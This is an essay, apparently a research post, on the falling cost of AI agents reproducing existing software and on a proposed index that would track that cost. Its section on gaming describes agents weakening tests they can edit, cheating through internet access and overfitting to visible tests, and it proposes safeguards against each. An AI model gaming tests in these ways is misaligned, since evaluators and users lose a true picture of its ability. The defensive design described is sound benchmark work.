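Finally, people reproducing software already know that the task is possible, while people doing other work may spend money on projects that turn out to be infeasible. Suppose half of these other projects are feasible, a feasible one costs $1,000, and people spend $5,000 on an infeasible one before giving up. The average cost per success is then $6,000, because there is one abandoned project for every success. If better agents cut the cost of a feasible project to $100, the average falls only to $5,100, unless people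 also learn to give up sooner.

New software also has no original for the model to have memorised.

### Why checking helps so much

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt credits agents' success on easily checked work to both self-correction and training. To separate the two, he compares tasks an agent can check as it works, tasks only the developer can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, training on more kinds of task won't by itself make agents as good at them as they are at copying software.

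A simple model shows how much self-correction can matter. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work, and one uncaught mistake ruins the project. If it catches none of its mistakes, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 hours. If it makes mistakes at the same rate but tests let it catch and fix 90% of them, it has the same chance of getting through about 690 hours. If it catches and fixes 99%, the figure is about 6,900 hours, or roughly three and a half working years.

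The last tenfold gain came from catching only nine more mistakes in every hundred. Greenblatt similarly argues that once agents can notice and repair most of their errors, each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the one before. But the gains can fail to carry over to other work. In the model, if a tenth of the serious mistakes in some kind of work are undetectable by any test, the agent's horizon stays at 690 hours however good its tests get.

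### Judgement, vague instructions and messy code

Greenblatt ran into this problem when trying to automate small AI safety research projects. His biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement: they made bad choices or treated poor results as good. He often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly, which meant paying for a lot of low-value work. Poor judgement can therefore make a project more expensive instead of making it fail. If an agent runs ten experiments where a good researcher would run two, each experiment must cost a fifth as much for the agent to break even.

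He thinks judgement is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. He thinks this may be because judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, except in areas where developers have trained models heavily on specific tasks. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

METR's tests in 2025 and 2026 also found code that worked but wasn't good enough to use without changes, and late in 2026 the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. These weaknesses remain, but the tests differ too much to show whether they are shrinking.

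Greenblatt used largely the same harness for several kinds of work in early 2026, so his results allow a rough comparison:

| Type of work | Human work that the agents matched |
|---|---|
| Large software projects that are cheap to check | 3 to 12 months |
| Small, fairly straightforward safety research projects | A day to a few weeks |
| Improving an already well-optimised part of AI research | A few days to a bit over a week |

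On the AI research task, the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas or choosing between them. They made perhaps a tenth as much progress as they did on the software projects, or less. These figures are one person's estimates from a handful of projects, and the research task was probably hard. Still, they are the most direct evidence that agents' success on large software projects doesn't fully carry over to other work.

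### Which parts of AI research look like reproduction

If cheap reproduction meant that AI research was also getting cheap, AI companies could use their models to build better models faster. Greenblatt thinks that little of today's AI research is the kind of work that agents do best. Testing an idea often requires an expensive experiment, and people need good judgement to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result.

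The work most like reproducing existing software is writing a fast version of an experiment or a model design from an exact specification. The agent can compare the fast version's output, at small scale, with that of a slow version the researchers already trust. Building simple internal tools also closely resembles reproducing software, as does experimenting with prompts and harnesses when a cheap benchmark can score them.

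Speeding up a full training run looks similar but is much harder to check. For example, engineers can save time by letting parts of the system run out of sync, but this may affect how well the model learns, and finding out can take a large run. If that run costs $100,000 and the agent's tokens cost $1,000, making the tokens free would save only about 1%.

Greenblatt is unsure whether building the practice tasks that developers use to train models is getting cheap. Agents can write these tasks, but it isn't easy to tell whether a task is good, and it's unclear how much harm it does if a fair share of them are flawed.

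On this basis he expects a moderate speed-up, after which companies run into some other limit. For example, if agents did 30% of the research work instantly and for free, the remaining 70% would take as long as before, so research would be at most 1.4 times as fast.

He nevertheless raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The main reasons were:

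- He hadn't expected agents to manage such large software projects yet, so he concluded that AI in general was further along than he had thought.
- The length of the projects that agents could finish seemed to be growing at an accelerating rate, and the same could happen in other areas.
- Better harnesses helped a lot on large tasks, so existing models can probably do more than most users have seen.
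- Even partial help with research brings the next models sooner.

He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, a reason separate from anything agents did with software.

The first reason is the most open to dispute. If agents succeed at large projects mainly because the work is easy to split up, as the relay argument suggests, their success is weaker evidence about AI in general. Later evidence better supports the point about harnesses. Factory's teams of agents did much better on ProgramBench than single agents, although ProgramBench also tests reproduction and the teams cost far more.

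The importance of a moderate speed-up depends on what limits research. Greenblatt thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would help a great deal. A commenter on his argument thought that agents mostly speed up discoveries that the available computing power already makes possible. In that case, research would go faster for a while and then be held up until more chips were available.

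### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt also made a forecast for the end of 2026, which is now close. He expected agents to have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas, and a horizon of hours or days at 90% reliability.

The port of Bun is some evidence for his view. Agents finished it in 11 days, and Sumner thought it would have taken three engineers a year. But the agents had the source code and an expert watching, and one published success can't show that agents succeed half the time.

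ProgramBench does count the failures. Judging by Epoch AI's estimate for gotree, most of the benchmark's programs would probably take an engineer weeks or months. Fable 5.2 comes close on most of them but copies only about one in five perfectly. This is a harsh test of Greenblatt's forecast, because the agents see no tests and have only six hours. He had in mind a budget closer to what a person would cost.

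METR's latest results are consistent with both views. GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week. If the horizon for easily checked software is still 20 times as long, it is 20 weeks, well short of "years". It would have to be 100 times as long to reach two years, which Greenblatt had considered plausible.

A horizon of a few years is possible but unproven, and there is no good evidence for a horizon of decades. His low figure for 90% reliability looks about right, since agents still fail on many fairly small programs. To find out whether the horizon is years or decades, someone would have to pick multi-year projects at random, give agents a realistic budget and report every failure.

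Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a more modest forecast that, by early 2027, agents inside AI companies will succeed more often than not on tasks that take one of the company's engineers a full day, and will perhaps make research engineering twice as fast. A one-week horizon on METR's tasks would easily be enough for those full-day tasks if company tasks are only two or three times harder than METR's, as Greenblatt estimates. It would fall short if the gap is closer to the factor of 33 or more that Naam calculated.

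### Moving Claude to AMD chips

Anthropic's move to AMD chips falls between copying a program and doing new research. In a recorded presentation to investors before the company's planned stock market listing, co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown said its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD hardware "in just three days with basically no human intervention". International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) quotes the presentation and adds that Mythos wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, the routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports that such work had previously taken up to 12 months.

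The three days cover less than the quotation suggests, because they refer only to prompt processing, the stage in which the model reads its input before answering, for one Claude model on one type of chip (the MI355X). Anthropic reports that the result ran at a useful speed. The three days don't include the work needed for writing the answers, training new models or serving customers reliably.

Brown had told what is probably the same story in July. In Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, an engineer connects Claude to a rack of MI355X chips, tells it to get the machine working and leaves for the weekend, while a graph of the model's speed keeps rising. Li Dan (李丹) reports in a Chinese news article, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, that the team had expected a big project.

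A lot was already known when Claude started. Anthropic had a working model on other hardware, so it knew what the output should look like. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, and AMD had published detailed recipes for running other large models on its chips, as Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) describe in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*. Nobody has reported which of these Claude used. But the goal was set, other models already ran well on the chip, and Claude could measure correctness and speed itself.

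The job still went beyond reproduction, because Claude had to make the code fast on a different chip and had no finished version to copy. It also roughly matches Greenblatt's prediction, earlier in the year, that agents' strengths would make using several kinds of chip more practical. It is therefore decent evidence that low costs extend to engineering work with a good automatic measure of success.

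It can't be used as a data point in a cost series, though, because Anthropic hasn't published what the three days cost. "Up to 12 months" is also the top of a range, so the typical saving must be smaller. Both companies also benefit from the story, since Anthropic was selling shares and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (AMD 2026).

A better test is coming, because Anthropic has ordered chips from AMD's next generation, the MI450 series, for 2027. Shan and colleagues note that the MI455X in that series has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels, so much of the work will have to be redone. If Anthropic published the tokens, chip time and staff hours for the whole move, including the stages not counted in the three days, outsiders could see how much cheaper this kind of engineering has become.

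A shortage of chips for testing may limit the savings. An engineer at AMD used to need a couple of servers to develop software that runs across several machines. Now one engineer can have dozens of agents, and each needs chips to test its code. Shan and colleagues report that AMD doesn't have enough chips, which keeps it from getting the full benefit of coding agents. Cheaper tokens would make the shortage worse.

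### What changes for companies

A company that can port software cheaply can do jobs it used to put off. In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz looks at one such job, in which the software company Asana used OpenAI's Codex to replace an outdated testing tool in two weeks, for about $12,000 in model and computing costs. OpenAI compared this with an estimate of five years and $6 million.

Orosz thought the $6 million was inflated and asked Asana about it. The company had made a generous estimate of how long an engineer would need to convert one file by hand, then multiplied it by the more than 3,000 files that were left. The five years was how long the job would have taken if engineers had treated it as a low-priority task and worked on it only when they had time.

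Airbnb estimated that converting 3,500 similar files by hand would take 1.5 engineer-years. At $300,000 a year, the salary in OpenAI's comparison, that is about $130 a file, or $390,000 for 3,000 files. Asana's engineers also spent a week and a half on the job, which adds about $9,000 to the cost of using agents and brings it to $21,000. On these figures, doing the work by hand would cost about 19 times as much as using agents, compared with 500 times in OpenAI's version.

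Orosz argues that the exact baseline hardly matters to the company, because doing the job by hand would have been foolish at either price. But this also means that Asana spent $21,000 on a job it would otherwise have left for years, rather than saving $390,000 or $6 million. A company that does ten such jobs spends $210,000 more on software, even though each job has become far cheaper.

Price still decides which jobs get done. Bun's $165,000 bill would pay for more than half a year of an engineer's time, and customers might notice no difference. Asana's $12,000 bill is about two weeks of an engineer's pay, but even then Orosz would try to cut the cost of later runs, for instance by using a model that is ten times cheaper. A firm's willingness to pay depends on what the port is worth to it, so a port may not be worth doing even if it costs far less than human labour.

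In every migration that Orosz discusses, engineers still had to plan the work, design the checks and stay involved throughout. Uber moved 600,000 tests to a newer testing tool with two engineers in four months. At $300,000 a year each, their time cost $200,000, not counting any spending on AI.

Review is the clearest example of work whose cost may fall more slowly. Reading all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new Copilot runtime would have cost about $240,000, on top of $120,000 in tokens. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only 30%, from $360,000 to $252,000. GitHub avoided most of the review expense by not reading everything, and other companies can do the same when their tests are good. Agents can also review code, as they did for Bun, but Anthropic still needed months of testing and human review for a new Messages API that took a week to write.

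Maintenance could even get more expensive. When code is cheap to write, companies will probably write more of it, and someone has to keep it all working. Cheaper agents will help with maintenance too, but so far they are worse at repeatedly extending a program than at copying a finished one. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce a company's liability for its software's mistakes. If a payroll system underpays 10,000 people by $50 each, the company owes them $500,000 whether the system cost $5 million or $5,000 to write.

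## How could reproduction cost be turned into a forecast?

Because the published costs come from different jobs, a forecaster needs an index of the cost of reproducing a fixed set of programs to a fixed standard, measured again at set dates. MirrorCode's leaderboard already has most of what this index needs, but it reports the share of programs each model solves, not the cost of reproducing them.

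### Choosing the programs

The testers start with a basket of perhaps 20 programs. These should range from a few thousand lines to several hundred thousand and include utilities, interpreters, databases and file converters. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he liked reimplementation because the same task can scale from a ten-line program to the Linux kernel. Some programs in the basket should be beyond today's agents. Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but agents could do many of its early tasks before it was released.

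Within each size class, the testers should draw programs at random before running any agent on them. Programs of middling difficulty best separate good models from bad ones, but picking only those distorts the cost estimate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) analysed 34 agent runs on 48 bug-fixing tasks. The hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and the middling ones $2.59, so sampling only the middling ones underestimated the cost of the full set by about 20%.

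Twenty programs is still a small basket. If two equally good agents get different results on *m* programs, the chance that every difference favours the same agent is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, or 6.3% for five programs and 3.1% for six. By the usual 5% standard, testers can't call one agent better unless it reproduces at least six more programs than the other, which is a gap of 30 percentage points in a basket of 20. Costs carry more information than passes and failures, so a cost index can pick up smaller changes, but a 10% move would still be weak evidence of a real change.

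About a quarter of the programs should stay private, and some should be newer than the models' training data, to limit the effect of memorised code.

### Fixing the task and the standard

Each agent should get the same materials as in MirrorCode, including the example tests. Without those tests, agents often stop early, so the index would partly measure when they give up. Agents must be able to run the original program but not read it. Yang and colleagues did this in ProgramBench by setting file permissions to block reverse-engineering tools. The testers should also store the whole environment, including compilers, as a disk image, so that a model from 2029 gets the same task as one from 2027.

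A copy should count as finished if it passes every held-out test and uses no more than twice the original's time and memory. The held-out tests should use several features together, as real users do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tests of single features and holds out tests that combine them.

The tests need checking before the first run. A trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of ProgramBench's automatically written tests on average before weak tests were filtered out, and 3.7% afterwards. Impossible tests would do more damage, because no copy could pass them, however much was spent. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argued that the whole benchmark had this problem, but Fable 5.2 has since passed every test on 38 of the benchmark's programs. Someone who didn't write the tests should therefore confirm that an agent could discover each tested behaviour. The set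 of tests should then stay fixed, because dropping a test after seeing which agents fail it makes the target easier to reach.

### Budget, harness and repeat runs

The budget should be in dollars and fairly generous, perhaps $5,000 per run, which is nearly twice the cost of MirrorCode's $2,600 run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, caps the cost of each run without telling the agent the cap. Testers can then use the same runs to find the success rate at any smaller budget, such as $500, by counting the tasks the agent had solved by the time it had spent that much.

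If an agent quits after spending $200, the run shows only that $200 wasn't enough, so the harness should tell the agent to continue until its example tests pass. If the copy then fails the held-out tests, the agent should start again with the remaining money, without learning which tests it failed. Each run then either succeeds at a known cost or fails after spending $5,000. Each program needs three runs at the very least. The median result can stand in for the expected cost, which nobody can calculate if any run fails.

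The choice of harness can affect cost as much as a year of progress. *EvoMaster* (2026) compares harnesses that all run GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting. On PostTrainBench, the cost per task was $4.85 with OpenHands and $31.58 with OpenClaw. On a coding version of PaperBench, it was $5.62 with OpenHands and $2.35 with OpenClaw. No single harness is cheapest on every benchmark, so the index needs two series. One would keep a simple harness fixed to isolate model progress, and the other would use the best public harness at each date, as a buyer would.

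Twice a year, on dates set in advance, the testers would run the strongest new models and rerun the model that was cheapest in the previous round. If the old model's cost changes while prices stay the same, the change is noise or a fault in the set-up. Companies withdraw old models, so at least one of the models tested should be an open-weight model that the testers can keep.

Researchers who measure reproduction cost should publish every run, including failures. ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues, sets a good example by publishing 12 models' results on each program, along with complete logs.

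### Programs that no agent can reproduce yet

When every run on a program fails, the testers know only that its cost is higher than the budget. Leaving such programs out makes the average too low, and can even turn progress into an apparent rise in cost. These five programs and their costs are invented:

| Invented program | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $40 |
| B | $400 | $160 |
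| C | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| D | More than $5,000 | $4,800 |
| E | More than $5,000 | More than $5,000 |
| Average of solved programs | $1,167 | $1,500 |
| Share solved for $5,000 or less | 60% | 80% |
| Median, with unsolved programs kept in | $3,000 | $1,000 |

No program became more expensive, but the average cost of the solved programs rose by 29% because it now includes D. If each unsolved program were counted at $5,000, the average would fall from $2,700 to $2,200, but these figures are only lower limits, because E might cost $6,000 or $6 million.

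The share solved moves in the right direction, but it ignores the savings on A, B and C. The median is the best headline figure because it doesn't depend on how expensive E is, only on E being in the upper half. The median can't be calculated if agents fail on more than half of the basket, so the testers should start with a basket that agents can mostly solve.

### Replacing programs that become trivial

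The testers should replace a program once it costs only a few dollars to reproduce, but simply swapping in a harder program would make the index jump.

Statisticians have the same problem when shoppers switch from one product to another. Under the IMF's guide *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, compilers of consumer price indices track prices for the old and new baskets side by side for a time and use the overlap to join the two series. IMF guidance on export and import prices describes a similar method for replacing a single product with one of different quality.

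Suppose the old basket's typical cost falls from $1,000 to $250 in a year, so an index that began at 100 stands at 25. At the end of that year, the same models reproduce the programs in a new, harder basket at a typical cost of $2,000. A year later, the new basket's typical cost is $800, so the index is 25 × 800/2,000, or 10. Without measurements of both baskets on the same date, a reader would see $250 followed by $800 and conclude that costs had more than tripled.

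An unlucky set of runs during the overlap would shift every later value, so the overlap should cover at least two dates and several models. The IMF guide recommends using a full year's prices rather than a single month's for a similar reason. Programs that agents still can't reproduce have no cost to link, so they have to stay in reserve. The linked index therefore won't show when a program first becomes possible to reproduce, which is another reason to publish the share of programs solved alongside it.

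The IMF recommends updating the weights in a price index at least every five years. A basket of software would probably need new programs every year, given how fast agents are improving.

### A forecast question that can be settled

Here is an example of a question precise enough to bet on: will an AI model reproduce gotree for $50 or less by 30 June 2027? The terms would be:

- Target: the version of gotree in MirrorCode's June 2026 release, with the materials supplied there and no source code or internet access.
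- Bar: the copy passes at least 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, and at least 495 of 500 new tests that the judge makes by running the original after the model's release.
- Budget: the judge makes five attempts with one model and divides their total token cost, at ordinary list prices, by the number of copies that meet the bar. The result must be $50 or less.
- Date: the public can buy access to the model by 30 June 2027, and the judge publishes the result by 31 August.
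- Judge: Epoch AI, if it agrees, using MirrorCode's public harness unchanged. If it publishes nothing by the deadline, the question is void.

To reach about $50, the cost would have to fall fivefold from the $251 run. Epoch AI reported other gotree runs at about $100, which would only have to halve.

If the question were vaguer, such as whether AI will be able to rebuild software like gotree for under $50 by mid-2027, people could dispute whether a copy counts. For example, if a copy cost less than $50 but failed the same single test as Epoch AI's best copies, the question could be resolved as either yes or no.

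They could also dispute the price. A company might announce a successful $40 run without mentioning the four failed runs that brought the total cost to $200. Or it might use half-price batch processing to cut the cost of a run from $90 to $45.

Third, people will probably argue about how much of the work the AI did. An engineer might have spent two days writing instructions for this one program, or given the agent the source code, which would make the job a port.

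### How wide the forecast stays

The simplest forecast assumes that the cost falls by the same proportion in each period. Suppose a program's cost on the index is $1,000 in March 2027 and $500 in September 2027. If the cost keeps halving every six months, it will be about $31 in September 2029.

Any two points fit such a curve perfectly, so the fit can't be used to estimate its own error. Gotree's runs ranged from $100 to $400, so each measurement could easily be off by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are in opposite directions, the true cost may have risen by an eighth or fallen by a factor of 4.5. The forecast for September 2029 then ranges from 81 cents to $1,200.

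Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a better method on the past costs of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk: in each period it changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past changes, and *K* is the typical size of a shock, the forecast error τ periods ahead has

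variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term accounts for future shocks, and the τ²/*m* term for possible error in the estimated trend. Two points give only one change, which isn't enough to estimate *K*.

If the next two measurements are $300 in March 2028 and $120 in September 2028, the trend is still roughly a halving every six months, and the central forecast for September 2029 only moves from $31 to $29. The 95% range narrows to $6 to $144, partly because the date is closer. For September 2030, two years after the last measurement, the range is 49 cents to $102, so the top is about 200 times the bottom.

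Even so, the forecast gives an 86% chance that the cost will be below $50 in September 2029. Farmer and Lafond argue for stating forecasts as probabilities, since a single number can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. They also point out that error bars based on how well a curve fits past data tend to be too narrow.

Pooling data from many technologies made the error estimates reliable. An index of 20 programs could pool its data in the same way, but one new model can make all 20 cheaper to reproduce at once, so they would give a forecaster much less information than 20 separate technologies.

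### Gaming and other ways to go wrong

AI developers could train on the basket. Building practice tasks is largely automatic. Yang and colleagues started from 30,459 public code projects for *ProgramGym*, and a developer could include the basket's public programs in a similar set. Forecasters can check for this by comparing public and private programs of similar size. If the cost falls to a quarter for the public programs but only to half for the private ones, forecasters should use the private figure. The testers also need the developer to agree not to train on the private runs, because those runs pass through its servers.

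Testing on private programs can't reveal whether an agent was trained on reproduction in general, because such training makes all programs cheaper to reproduce, including private ones. To detect it, the testers could have each agent add a few features to a finished program. If reproducing programs gets much cheaper but adding features doesn't, the index is a poor guide to other software work.

Recorded costs can differ for reasons unrelated to the technology. Srinivasan and Menzies found that some runs of OpenAI's o3 looked five times as expensive as others because the records used an older price list. One run had a published cost of $489, but they calculated $42, apparently because the published figure counted cached tokens twice. An index should publish the number of tokens of each type and ignore temporary discounts. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, releases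 a usage record for every call so that anyone can recalculate its costs at later prices.

Human help is harder to detect in a total. The index's staff should run the agents, with the same published harness and instructions for every program, so that nobody can add advice about a particular one. Companies could submit their own results to a separate list if they include complete logs. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes a similar policy, which now requires logs for every passing attempt, gives no credit for solutions found on the internet, and removes entries that cheat. An index would also need the logs of failed attempts.

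Logs alone may not be enough to determine whether a model cheated. When Yang and colleagues had nine AI judges look for cheating in ProgramBench runs with internet access, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the stronger models. It is safer to make cheating impossible, for example by cutting off internet access.

Agents can also weaken tests they can edit, so the scoring tests should sit on a separate machine, as in MirrorCode. Before each round, the testers should confirm that a deliberately broken copy still fails these tests. They should also compare visible and held-out results, because a copy that passes 99% of the visible tests but only 70% of the held-out ones has been fitted to the visible examples rather than to the program's general behavior.

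### What the index would cost

Suppose a model reproduces 12 of the 20 programs at gotree's cost of $251 each and four at Epoch AI's figure of $2,600 each, and fails on the other four after spending $5,000 on each. One pass through all 20 would cost about $33,400, and three would cost about $100,000. By comparison, one pass of a leading model through the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

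The failures account for $60,000 of the $100,000. The testers could save $40,000 by repeating a failed run only when the copy came close to passing. Testing four models twice a year would then cost about $480,000.

Testers could use cheap trials to limit the number of models. Srinivasan and Menzies calculated that comparing all 34 of their agents on every task cost $5,400. In simulations, dropping the weaker half after each round cost $354 and picked a competitive, affordable agent about 80% of the time. That assumes testers know each task's cost in advance, so real trials would save less.

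Salaries would cost at least as much as the tokens. Adamczewski was the main engineer on MirrorCode and thought that having three engineers would have sped it up a lot. Two engineers at $300,000 a year each would bring the cost of the index to just over $1 million a year.

A much smaller version could start immediately, with two models each making three attempts at each of ten programs about as difficult as gotree. Tokens would cost about $15,000 per test date, or $30,000 a year. This version would provide no evidence about large programs, but it would produce four comparable data points after 18 months.
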